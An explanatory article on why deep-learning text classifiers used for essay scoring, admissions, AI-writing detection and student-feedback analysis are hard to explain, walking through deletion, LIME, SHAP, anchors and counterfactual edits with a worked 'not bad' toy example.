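# Interpretability of Deep Learning Text Classifiers in High-Stakes Educational Decisions: Methods and Limits

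## How neural text classifiers work and why they are hard to explain

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a label or a score to a text. For example, it may label a course comment as positive or negative, or score an essay from one to six. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output through long chains of arithmetic. Their parameters, the internal numbers used in this arithmetic, come from training on example texts rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The output does not show how the words in the text led to it. Interpretability research tries to explain this, either by examining a finished model or by building one whose workings a person can follow.

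The need is greatest where an output feeds a high-stakes decision, meaning one with a lasting effect on a student, such as a grade, an admission, a placement or a misconduct finding. (The phrase is looser than "high-risk", which is a legal category in European Union law.)

### Uses on student writing

Essay scoring is the oldest use. The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026) describes a system that Legend.org is developing for about 400 schools that issue records of skills instead of A–F grades. A teacher uploads a piece of work, and the system makes a first assessment against state, school or teacher standards. The company's co-founder says that the teacher always chooses the final grade. Some state tests rely more on automation. In Texas, an automated engine does most of the initial scoring of written answers, and thousands of reading results rose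 after human rescoring, according to Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026).

Admissions offices have begun to score application essays in a similar way. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) names Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology among the adopters, and Fortune (2025) quotes the University of North Carolina's statement that AI programs supply "data points" about applicants' essays and transcripts. At Virginia Tech, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale until the 2025–26 cycle, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Under the new rule, described in Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), an AI model replaces one of the two readers, and a second person reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points. People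 still make every admission decision, but the AI score determines which essays get a second human reading, so a careless reader's score goes unchecked if the AI score happens to be close to it.

Detectors of AI writing estimate whether a machine wrote a text, and a misconduct finding may depend on the result. The best-known supplier is Turnitin, which also sells plagiarism checking. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) tells staff that the university did not renew its contract, on legal advice about changed terms, and that the service stopped in June 2026. Accusations of AI use, whether or not a detector prompts them, can affect a student's grades. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reported that a University of Houston-Downtown student received an F over allegedly AI-generated assignments and then won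 an appeal.

Schools also scan student accounts for signs of danger or distress, to help decide whether adults should step in over something a student has written. The district of Lawrence, Kansas, hired Gaggle, a monitoring company whose AI searches students' files and online activity for possible safety risks, and later switched to a similar service, ManagedMethods. Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025, alleging violations of privacy and press freedom. A jury trial is set for January 2027 (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

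Sentiment analysis, which sorts comments by the attitude they express, usually affects a course or a teacher more than a single student. In *NEU-ESC*, Mai, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 32,966 comments from Vietnamese student forums and trained classifiers to label them neutral, positive, negative or toxic, so that universities could notice and answer complaints.

This last use dominates research on student evaluations. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (Eicher and da Silva, 2026) is a scoping review, a survey that maps a field without pooling its results. It covers 421 studies from 2015 to 2026 that applied language processing to students' written comments on teaching. Sentiment analysis appears in 300 of them (71.3%), and general text classification, the next most common task, in 98. The table gives the number of studies that used each type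 of model. Many studies used several, so the rows overlap.

| Type of model | Studies | First appears | Studies in 2025 | Studies that reached intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists and hand-written rules | 106 | 2015 | 16 | 20 |
| Classical machine learning | 181 | 2015 | 37 | 14 |
| Neural networks other than pretrained transformers | 111 | 2016 | 25 | 3 |
| Pretrained transformers | 92 | 2019 | 29 | 10 |
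| Large language models | 34 | 2022 | 15 | 8 |

Classical methods were still the most common in 2025, although newer models are now used alongside them. The last column counts the studies, only 49 of 421, in which instructors, administrators or other intended users at least evaluated the output, or in which an institution tried the system. The literature therefore contains much more evidence on whether labels match human labels than on whether anyone can act on them. Eicher and da Silva could not obtain 527 of the 1,484 reports they sought, and the missing reports tend to be recent, so newer models are probably undercounted.

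### One comment through a transformer

The models in the last two rows both use a network design called the transformer. The invented comment "The lectures were not bad" will illustrate how it works.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. These five words are common enough to be one token each, but a rarer word such as "unmotivating" would probably be split into pieces. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and the many classifiers descended from it also put a marker token at the front. This token doesn't stand for a word, and the model uses it to gather information about the whole comment.

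Each token then becomes a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. The base version of BERT looks up 768 numbers for each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry, then adds to them a second set of numbers that encodes the token's position. At this stage, the row for "bad" is the same whether the word before it is "not" or "very".

Context enters in the layers that follow. In each layer an operation called attention rebuilds every token's vector as a mixture of information from all the tokens in the comment. To find the proportions for token *i*, the layer computes a relevance score *s* for every token *j* and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

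share of *j* in the new vector of *i* = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ), with *s*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

Here *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are two lists of *d* numbers, which the layer obtains by multiplying the vectors of tokens *i* and *j* by tables of trained parameters. Their product is large when large numbers of the same sign appear in the same positions in both lists. Suppose that for "bad" the score is 2 with "not", 1 with itself and 0 with the marker and the other three words. The exponentials are then 7.39, 2.72 and 1 for each of the other four tokens, for a total of 14.11. The new vector for "bad" is therefore a mixture of 52% from "not", 19% from "bad" and about 7% from each of the rest. A small network then transforms each token's vector separately, and the layer adds the results of both steps to the token's existing vector. Base BERT computes 12 such mixtures in each of its 12 layers, so even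 a five-word comment produces 144 sets of these percentages.

After the last layer the marker's vector depends on every word of the comment and on their order. The usual classifier, and one of the designs that Mai and colleagues describe, passes this one vector to a small output layer. In the simplest case the output layer multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a trained weight, adds the products and a constant to get a score *z*, and squeezes *z* into a probability:

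P(negative) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A *z* of 0 gives 0.50, and a *z* of −1.39 gives 0.20. A classifier with several labels computes one score per label and turns the scores into shares, as attention does. An essay scorer can skip the squeezing and return a number on the marking scale.

The parameters are set in two rounds of training, which *Sentiment Analysis Meets Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Diwali, Saeedi and colleagues, describes for BERT. In pre-training, the network learns to fill in masked words across a huge body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the parameters on labelled examples of the task, such as comments with a sentiment or essays with a mark. Fine-tuning rewards only a match with the label, so two networks that match equally well may compute their answers differently. A large language model has the same kind of layers but produces text one token at a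 time. To score an essay with one, a user can supply the essay and the rubric (the written criteria human raters use) and read the mark from the reply.

### A model with readable weights

Older classifiers work from word counts. Almutairi (2025), in *Sentiment Analysis in Learning Management Systems Understanding Student Feedback at Scale*, trained one on comments from the website RateMyProfessor and took the correct labels from the stars that students had awarded. The model is a logistic regression. It gives each word in its vocabulary a weight *w*, multiplies the weight by a figure *x* for how prominent the word is in the comment, and adds everything up:

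*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The same squeezing formula turns *z* into a probability. Each *x* is a word's count, scaled down if the word is common to many comments, so "course" matters less than "boring". Anyone can print the weights and sort them, and the sorted list is a complete description of the model. If "boring" has a weight of 1.2 towards the negative label, it adds exactly 1.2 times its *x* to a comment's score for that label, and no other word in the comment can change that weight.

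Almutairi compared this logistic regression with an older type of neural network that reads a comment word by word in both directions and then applies an attention layer. The network labelled 80% of its test comments correctly and the logistic regression 77%. These scores are hard to compare because the published error counts imply that 64% of the network's test comments were positive, against 47% for the logistic regression. Labelling every comment positive would have scored 64% on the network's test set.

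A word-count model loses word order. "Not engaging but informative" and "engaging but not informative" contain the same words, so they get the same score. Preparing the text can also remove meaning. Almutairi removed common function words with a standard software library whose default English list includes "not". Unless the list was changed, "not bad" would reach the model as "bad".

### Sources of opacity

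A transformer's parameters can also be printed, but reading them explains little, partly because no single number in a vector stands for an idea such as "praise" or "negation". Networks spread each property over many units, and each unit helps represent many properties. This can happen without any loss of information. Suppose *a* measures how much praise a comment contains, *b* measures how formal it is, and the network stores *a* + *b* in one unit and *a* − *b* in another. The next layer can still recover praise by adding the two units and halving the result, but a person who inspects the units one at a time finds only mixtures of praise and formality. With 768 units, there are unlimited ways to mix properties.

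Context also makes these classifiers hard to explain. Diwali and colleagues contrast early word embeddings, which gave "bank" the same vector whether it meant a riverbank or a financial bank, with BERT's, which depend on the rest of the sentence. Student comments contain many words whose meaning changes with context. "Hard" is a complaint in "the exam was unfairly hard" and close to a compliment in "she works hard for her students". A model that handles both correctly cannot have one weight for "hard", so it has no fixed table of word effects, and any figure for a word's effect holds only for a particular text.

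Transformers are also very large. Mai and colleagues list 135 million parameters for the base version of PhoBERT, a Vietnamese relative of BERT, and 550 million for the larger version of the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa; large language models commonly have billions. By comparison, Almutairi chose a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. Size alone would not make a model opaque, but a transformer's parameters cannot be read one at a time, as the entries in even a very large dictionary can, because what each parameter does depends on the values that reach it from the layers below and on what the layers above do with the result.

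A classifier can be accurate for reasons unrelated to the quality it is meant to measure. Length is the usual example. Longer essays tend to earn higher marks from human raters, so a scorer that mostly tracked word count would agree with them fairly often. In the sentiment data that Mai and colleagues assembled, negative comments average 34 words and neutral ones 23, so a classifier could gain some accuracy from length alone. Neutral comments also make up 69% of the collection, so a classifier that always answered "neutral" would be right about that often, compared with 83.7% for the best model in the study. These figures do not prove that the model uses length, but its accuracy cannot rule that out.

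In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) express the same worry in the language of educational testing. They work for No More Marking, which has used AI judges of student writing for a year. They define reliability as whether a repeated assessment would give the same result, and validity as whether the result measures what it should. Different markers would all agree on the score for a ten-word spelling test, but that score reveals little about how well a student writes. Similarly, agreement between a classifier and human raters does not show what the classifier responds to. Published work on course comments seldom goes beyond such agreement. Of the 421 studies Eicher and da Silva reviewed, 93 included an analysis of errors and 33 included validation on outside data, where many shortcuts would fail.

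### A toy classifier

An invented classifier, small enough to check by hand, illustrates the dependence on context. It takes the comment "not bad" and returns the probability that the comment is negative. Either word can be hidden by replacing it with a blank that carries no information.

| Words visible | P(negative) |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 |
| "not" only | 0.60 |
| "bad" only | 0.90 |
| "not bad" | 0.20 |

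A sensible reader might give the same numbers. When no words are visible, the classifier favors neither complaint nor praise. "Not" alone suggests a complaint, "bad" alone makes one almost certain, and the two together are mild praise.

Suppose now that someone wants to explain the classifier with a fixed weight for each word, so that the output is a starting value plus the weights of the visible words. The first row fixes the starting value at 0.50. The second row then requires a weight of 0.10 for "not", and the third a weight of 0.40 for "bad". For the full phrase the sum is

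0.50 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 1.00

while the classifier returns 0.20. The first three rows leave no freedom in the choice of weights, so no other choice can repair the fourth. Compromise does not help much either. The sum that comes closest to all four outputs, measured by squared error, misses every one of them by 0.20.

Neither word has a fixed effect on the output, because each word's effect depends on whether the other is visible. Uncovering "not" raises the output by 0.10 when "bad" is hidden but lowers it by 0.70 when "bad" is visible. Uncovering "bad" raises the output by 0.40 when "not" is hidden but lowers it by 0.40 when "not" is visible.

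Adding the words' weights before the squeezing step, as logistic regression does, works no better than adding probabilities. On that scale "not" would be worth 0.41 and "bad" 2.20, and their sum of 2.60 corresponds to a probability of 0.93. Replacing the squeezing formula with any other rising curve would fail in the same way, because each word on its own pushes the output above 0.50, so their sum must put the full phrase above 0.90.

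Adding a weight of −0.80 that applies only when both words are visible would solve the problem. Word-count models can include such terms for pairs of words, but the 17,583 different words Almutairi counted before trimming the vocabulary allow about 309 million ordered pairs, and a term for "not bad" would still miss "not at all bad". Attention lets a transformer combine "not" with "bad" at any distance without storing an entry for each pair. This makes the transformer more accurate on such phrases, but it also means the model has no readable list of weights.

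### Terms for kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why an essay received a 3 when its author expected a 4. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many texts, such as whether a scorer gives higher marks to longer essays across a whole year group. A student contesting a mark needs a local explanation, while an examination board deciding whether to buy the scorer needs a global one. One cannot be reliably inferred from the other. For example, length may have little effect on a scorer's marks on average, but the scorer may still have marked a particular essay down for being short.

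A post-hoc method explains a model after training, without changing it. The table above shows one such method, which hides the words of a comment from a trained classifier one at a time and records how the output changes. A model is intrinsically interpretable if its own computation can serve as the explanation, as with the logistic regression on professor reviews and its printed weights. Diwali and colleagues note that many researchers treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, whereas the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses "explainable" only for post-hoc accounts of opaque models and "interpretable" for models that a person can understand as built.

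The faithfulness of an explanation is the degree to which it reflects what drove the classifier's output, and its plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. For example, an essay scorer might respond mainly to length, while an explanation tool highlights the thesis statement as the reason for a high mark. An English teacher would find the highlight convincing, but it is unfaithful, because replacing the thesis statement with a sentence of filler would not change the mark. There is a good argument for showing teachers the faithful explanation, that the essay has 640 words, because most of them would reject length as a reason for a mark.

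Faithfulness also depends on what an explanation claims. For the toy classifier, the statement that "bad" adds 0.40 to the probability of a negative label is correct if "not" is hidden, but wrong for the student's full comment, where "bad" lowers that probability by 0.40.

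## Explaining a prediction by changing the text

A school that buys an essay scorer usually cannot inspect its parameters, but it can submit a text and read the score. Several post-hoc methods need only this access, because they change the text, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published methods all work by removing part of the input and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Most of these methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each word, sentence or measured property a number for how much it contributed to the output.

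The toy classifier is small enough to run by hand on every combination of hidden and visible words. Its probability of a negative label is 0.50 with both words hidden, 0.60 with only "not" visible, 0.90 with only "bad" visible and 0.20 with the full phrase "not bad" visible.

### Deleting one word

The simplest method hides a single word and records the difference. If *f* is the classifier's output for the text *x*, then

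score of word *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*)

Hiding "not" leaves "bad", so "not" scores 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70. Hiding "bad" leaves "not", so "bad" scores 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40. Both words lower the probability of a negative label, and "not" lowers it more. A text of *n* words needs *n* + 1 runs of the classifier, which is feasible even for a long essay.

Anyone can repeat these tests and get the same numbers, but they do not split the output among the words. They add up to −1.10, while the output for the full phrase differs from the output for blank text by only −0.30. "Not" and "bad" express mild praise only together, and the method counts the loss of that combination once for each word.

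Words that duplicate each other cause the opposite error. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule-based model that rates the taste of a beer. The model gives "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6, and would give the same score if either adjective were deleted. Deleting one word at a time therefore assigns both adjectives an importance of zero, even though deleting both would make the rating neutral. A student comment that calls a course "boring and dull" could produce the same result.

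### Ways to hide a word

The formula does not specify what "without" means. A program can cut the word out, which shortens the text and may break its grammar. It can put a placeholder there instead, such as the tokens that BERT uses for padding or for unknown words. Or it can ask a language model which words would fit the gap, run the classifier on each candidate *w*, and average the outputs by how likely each candidate is:

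*f*(*x* without *i*) = Σ *p*(*w* given the other words) × *f*(*x* with *w* in place of *i*)

The choice of replacement can change the explanation considerably. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that assigns "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look important, but replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. Kim and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the padding token, since networks tend to be less confident about inputs unlike their training data. Across 500 explanations of movie reviews, words that people had tagged as neutral received an average importance score of 0.175 with padding and 0.053 when predictions were averaged over possible replacements.

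Averaging takes a lot of computation, because BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries and each one could fill the gap. It also shrinks the original word's score, because that word is usually among the candidates. Suppose that a language model fills the gap in "___ bad" with "not" 60% of the time and "very" 40% of the time, and that the toy classifier returns 0.95 for "very bad". The average is then 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.50, and "not" scores −0.30 instead of −0.70. If the language model gave "not" a probability of 99%, the score would shrink to −0.01, even though the classifier had not changed.

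In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found this effect in practice. In one of their sentences, BERT fills the gap in "___ air balloons" with "hot" at a probability of 0.9997, so "hot" gets a score near zero. The score stayed near zero when they replaced the weights of the classifier's output layer with random numbers. They found no evidence that averaged replacement beats plain deletion when a method hides one word at a time. Realistic replacements did help LIME, described next, which hides about half the words at once. Deleting that many words leaves very damaged sentences. The improvement appeared when they retrained the classifier without the top-ranked words, but not in comparisons with words that people had highlighted.

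### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains a single prediction of any classifier. LIME trains a simpler model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the classifier's outputs. The surrogate's output is a starting value plus a weight for each visible word, and it only has to match the classifier's output on texts close to the original.

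Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the released software does with a text of *d* distinct words:

1. It draws a random number *s* between 1 and *d*, picks *s* words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them.
2. It runs the classifier on what remains and records the output.
3. It repeats this to build a collection of variants, 5,000 by default.
4. It gives each variant *k* a weight π*ₖ* that falls as more words go missing, then finds the starting value *b*₀ and word weights *b*ᵢ that minimise

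Σₖ π*ₖ* × (*f*(*x*ₖ) − *b*₀ − Σᵢ *b*ᵢ*z*ₖᵢ)² + a small penalty on large weights

Here *z*ₖᵢ is 1 if word *i* is visible in variant *k* and 0 if it is not. The closeness weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − *s*/*d*))² / 2ν²)

where ν, the width, is 0.25 by default. A variant that has lost one word in twenty gets a weight of almost 1, one that has lost half its words gets 0.50, and one that has lost three quarters gets 0.14. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of words and then fit weights for those words only.

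In its simplest form, LIME gives all variants equal weight. The best fit to the four toy outputs then has a starting value of 0.70, a weight of −0.30 for "not" and a weight of 0 for "bad". It predicts 0.40 for the full phrase, where the classifier returns 0.20. The fit accounts for only 36% of the variation in the four outputs. This percentage measures the surrogate's fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the original model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if a model is highly non-linear even near the text in question. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. A teacher who sees only "not: −0.30, bad: 0" cannot tell how poor the fit is.

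The default closeness weights change the result. When each of the four variants is entered once, the full phrase has a closeness weight of 1, the one-word texts 0.50 each, and the blank text 0.0003. The blank text therefore has almost no effect on the fit, which passes through the other three outputs. The word weights become −0.70 and −0.40, the same as the deletion scores, but the starting value is 1.30, which is impossible for a probability. Changing this one setting moves the score for "bad" from zero to −0.40.

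Mardaoui and Garreau found that changing the width can reverse a word's sign. In one text, "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. They also found that, for a linear model, LIME's weight for a word is close to the model's own weight multiplied by the figure for the word's prominence in the text, as it should be in a correct explanation.

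LIME has proved useful for finding shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out texts. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Measuring accuracy had not revealed this problem. An essay scorer could similarly rely on a heading or a prompt number, and a few dozen LIME explanations might expose it.

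### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is on the team. To apply it to a text, one hides every word, then reveals the words one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the prediction. This credit depends on the order, so the rule averages each word's credit over all possible orders.

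"Not bad" has two orders. Each word's effect depends on whether the other is already visible, so the two orders give different credits.

| Order | Credit to "not" | Credit to "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| "bad", then "not" | −0.70 | +0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.30 | 0 |

The two values add up to −0.30, the change in output from the blank text to the full phrase. However, the zero for "bad" can be misleading, because the word raises the output by 0.40 in one order and lowers it by 0.40 in the other, and the two changes cancel out in the average.

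For a text with *M* words, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × ( *f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*) )

where *S* is a set of visible words and |*S*| is its size. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized this rule under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They considered every method that explains an output as a starting value plus one number per feature, and required three properties. The starting value and the numbers must add up to the actual output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other features are present. Only Shapley values satisfy all three.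 SHAP also works with features other than words. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, apply it to measured properties of student writing.

The drawback is the computing time, because the formula uses the model's output for every variant of the text. Each word can be visible or hidden, so a comment of 20 words has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 variants. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023), running 2,000 variants of a short text through BERT took about 20 seconds on a fast graphics processor. At that rate, computing exact values would take about three hours for 20 words and about 350 years for 40 words.

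Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum of words to a sample of variants, as LIME does, but with different weights. A variant with *m* visible words gets the weight

(*M* − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose *m* words from *M*) × *m* × (*M* − *m*) ]

This weight is infinite for the blank text and the full text, so the fit must match both exactly. For "not bad", the fit starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.20, and it divides the change into −0.30 and 0, which are the Shapley values. As a result, it is off by 0.40 on each of the one-word texts. For a text of any length, the method returns exact Shapley values if the fit includes all the variants and an estimate if it includes only a sample.

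### Why repeated runs differ

Sampling the orders makes the scores vary by chance. Someone who drew only one random order for "not bad" could report +0.10 for "not" and −0.40 for "bad" on one run, then −0.70 and +0.40 on another. Both words would change sign, although each pair of scores adds up to the correct −0.30.

Yang and colleagues measured how serious this is for a BERT model that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They used Kernel SHAP to explain each of 500 reviews five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which variants the program draws. The table shows how closely the word rankings from two runs agreed, where 1 means identical rankings.

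| Variants per review | Rank correlation between runs | Words shared by the two top fives | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |

With 200 variants, a common setting, two runs shared on average about one of their five most important words. Sampling 25 complete word orders worked better, with a correlation of 0.84, but took about three minutes per review. Results were worse for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens.

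As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained a second network to predict the word scores directly from the text. This network takes less than 50 milliseconds and always gives the same scores for the same text. Those scores can still be inaccurate, as can explanations from a supplier that fixes the random seed so that they never vary. To find out whether an explanation is stable, someone has to generate it with several seeds and compare the results.

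### Explaining long essays by sentence

Explanations of long texts often treat each sentence as one unit, because hiding words in a 400-word essay creates far too many variants to sample well, and a reader could do little with 400 separate numbers. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) computed one Shapley value per sentence for transcripts of mathematics lessons, the longest of which had 263 sentences. Their models rated the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. The fine-tuned models encode each sentence separately before combining them, so hiding one sentence doesn't change the vectors of the others. In a model that reads the whole text at once, hiding a sentence changes the context of all the others.

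Twenty sentences have as many variants as 20 words, so changing whole sentences can still require too many model runs. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, reduce the number of runs in two ways. They limit the number of variants to a fixed multiple of the number of units, for example ten, and they start with sentences and break only the most important ones into phrases or words. For an essay of 20 sentences with 20 words each, the first pass would take 200 runs. Splitting two sentences into words would leave 58 units and take 580 more runs, for a total of 780, compared with 4,000 for all 400 words at the same rate. They tested the method on summaries and answers to questions, not on essay scores, but it needs only a numerical output, which an essay scorer already supplies.

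A sentence score is coarser than a word score, and it can mislead because deleting a sentence also shortens the essay. If a scorer gives longer essays higher scores, every sentence gets some credit for its length, and the longest sentences may appear to be the best argued. Replacing a sentence with filler of equal length would help separate the effect of its content from that of its length. Sentence scores are also of little use for judging qualities of the whole essay, such as the order of its arguments.

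### Anchors

The three researchers behind LIME published another method in 2018, called anchors. An anchor is a small set of words from the text that is enough to keep the classifier's label nearly always the same, whatever happens to the other words. Its precision is the probability that the label survives:

precision of *A* = P(label of a variant = original label, given that all words in *A* stay visible)

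*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) describes how the released program estimates the precision of a candidate set of words. The program keeps those words, replaces each of the other words with an unknown-word token with probability one half, and counts how often the label stays the same. It looks for the shortest set with a precision of at least 0.95. A set's coverage is the share of texts in a collection that contain all its words, and short sets tend to have higher coverage.

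Suppose the toy classifier labels a comment negative when the probability is above 0.50, so "not bad" is not labeled negative. If "not" stays visible, "bad" is hidden half the time. Hiding "bad" raises the output to 0.60 and flips the label, so the precision of "not" is 0.5. The precision of "bad" is also 0.5, because hiding "not" raises the output to 0.90. Only the whole phrase is an anchor, with a precision of 1, which matches how a person would read it. Lopardo and colleagues give a similar example from a positive restaurant review that includes "The service is not bad". The anchor consists of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

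A 20-word comment has more than a million candidate sets. The program starts with single words and adds one word at a time to the most promising sets, so it can miss the best one. Repetition can also hide a word that matters. For example, a classifier might label a comment negative only if it contains both "boring" and "lecture". If a comment uses "boring" once and "lecture" five times, the chance that all five copies of "lecture" disappear is 1 in 32. "Boring" alone therefore has a precision of 0.97 and qualifies as the anchor, and the explanation leaves out a word that the rule requires. For an essay scorer, the user must also decide what counts as the same result, such as a score that still rounds to 3.

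### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit is a change to the text that changes the result. The aim is usually to find the smallest one:

choose *x*′ to minimise distance(*x*, *x*′), on condition that the label of *x*′ differs from the label of *x*

The distance might be the number of words deleted, added or replaced. For "not bad", deleting "not" is a counterfactual edit because it raises the probability of a negative label from 0.20 to 0.90. Deleting "bad" is another, though it raises the probability only to 0.60. Both edits change one word, so the formula ranks them equally. A program that prints only the first edit it finds gives a true but incomplete answer.

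Covert and colleagues point out that removing features is a simple kind of counterfactual reasoning about what the output would have been without them. Counterfactual edits can also add or replace words. In Kim and colleagues' example about "great fun", replacing the comma with "not" cuts the probability of a positive label from 0.979 to 0.457, so the classifier now favours the negative label.

The amount of computation depends on which edits are allowed. A 20-word comment has 20 single deletions and 190 deletions of two words. If any of the 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary can replace a word, there are about 610,000 single replacements. Using only the ten most likely words for each position reduces this to 200 and avoids most nonsensical edits.

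An edit that raises an essay's score does not necessarily improve the essay. If adding 60 words of filler would turn a 3 into a 4, that is good evidence that the scorer is flawed, but it would be bad advice to give a student. Similarly, an edit may switch an AI-writing detector's label from "machine" to "human" without changing who wrote the text. Such an edit shows only how close the text was to the detector's threshold.

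### Why correct calculations give different answers

All the toy results are calculated exactly, without sampling, from the same four outputs. They differ because each method compares those outputs differently. Deletion compares the full phrase with each one-word text and does not use the blank text. Shapley values average over every order of adding the words, including the steps that start from the blank text. LIME's result moves between these two as its kernel width changes. Anchors and counterfactual edits depend only on whether the label flips, not on the size of the change in output.

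Covert and colleagues attribute the differences among removal methods to three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the results. Two tools can therefore disagree about an essay even when both work properly. Many published studies report such disagreement.

Another of Camburu and colleagues' models scores a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. It gives "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" a score of 0.9 because the review contains "very good".

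| Word | Deletion score | Shapley value | In the smallest set that keeps the output at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.20 | 0.42 | yes |
| "very" | 0.20 | 0.12 | yes |
| "nice" | 0 | 0.37 | no |

Even though the model's rules are fully visible here, there is no single correct ranking. An explanation could leave out "nice" because it played no part in the result for this review, or include it because it would have produced a 0.7 if "good" had been missing. Camburu and colleagues argue that the choice is the user's, so the user has to know what each method measures.

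### LIME on student comments about a curriculum

Das, Anik and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Education*, applied LIME to students' views on outcome-based education, which plans courses around the skills students should have at the end. They collected 478 responses from students and one from a faculty member, split them into sentences and labelled each sentence positive or negative. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and compared it with five classical methods.

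DistilBERT labelled 96% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 91% for logistic regression, 88% for naive Bayes, 87% for a random forest, 83% for a support vector machine and 71% for a nearest-neighbour method. Only DistilBERT labelled "I wish I could say something good but I can't because it's too bad" as negative. It correctly labelled every positive sentence but only 88% of the negative ones. These figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the test sentences were negative, so labelling every sentence positive would have been right at least two thirds of the time. The table must contain an error, because it gives logistic regression an F1 score of 0.94 on positive sentences, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.93. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall, so it cannot exceed both.

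LIME highlighted "helps", "think" and "effective" in positive sentences, and "problems", "face" and "not helpful" in negative ones. Das and colleagues took this as evidence that the model picks out the critical features, though they noted that some highlighted words were neutral. Students may often write "I think it helps" or "the problems we face", so the classifier could have learned "think" and "face" as habits of phrasing, like "Posting" in the atheism example. The highlights could also be noise from LIME's sampling.

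The study contains no test that would distinguish between these possibilities. It reports no repeated runs with other seeds or widths, and no check of whether deleting the highlighted words changes the predictions more than deleting other words. Das and colleagues, like Almutairi, also removed common function words before training, which may have included "not". If so, the highlighted "not helpful" needs another explanation. Most of the highlighted words look sensible, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible but does not establish whether they are faithful.

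### Which method answers a student's question

A student who asks what counted toward a result needs a feature attribution. Shapley values are best if the student wants shares that add up to the result, provided that someone has checked their stability. Deletion scores answer the narrower question of how much each word or sentence mattered given the rest of the essay. LIME can give either kind of answer, depending on its settings, so its scores are hard to interpret without the kernel width and the quality of the fit. A student who asks which words were enough to get the label needs an anchor instead.

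A counterfactual edit to the text can show what would have changed the result, and a list of important words is no substitute. For example, the Shapley value of "bad" in "not bad" is zero, which suggests that the word made no difference, but deleting it flips the label. For a student appealing a score, the most useful edits are those that should not affect it, such as substituting a synonym or correcting a typing error. If one of these moves the score across a grade boundary, the student has a specific objection that a human marker can check by reading both versions.

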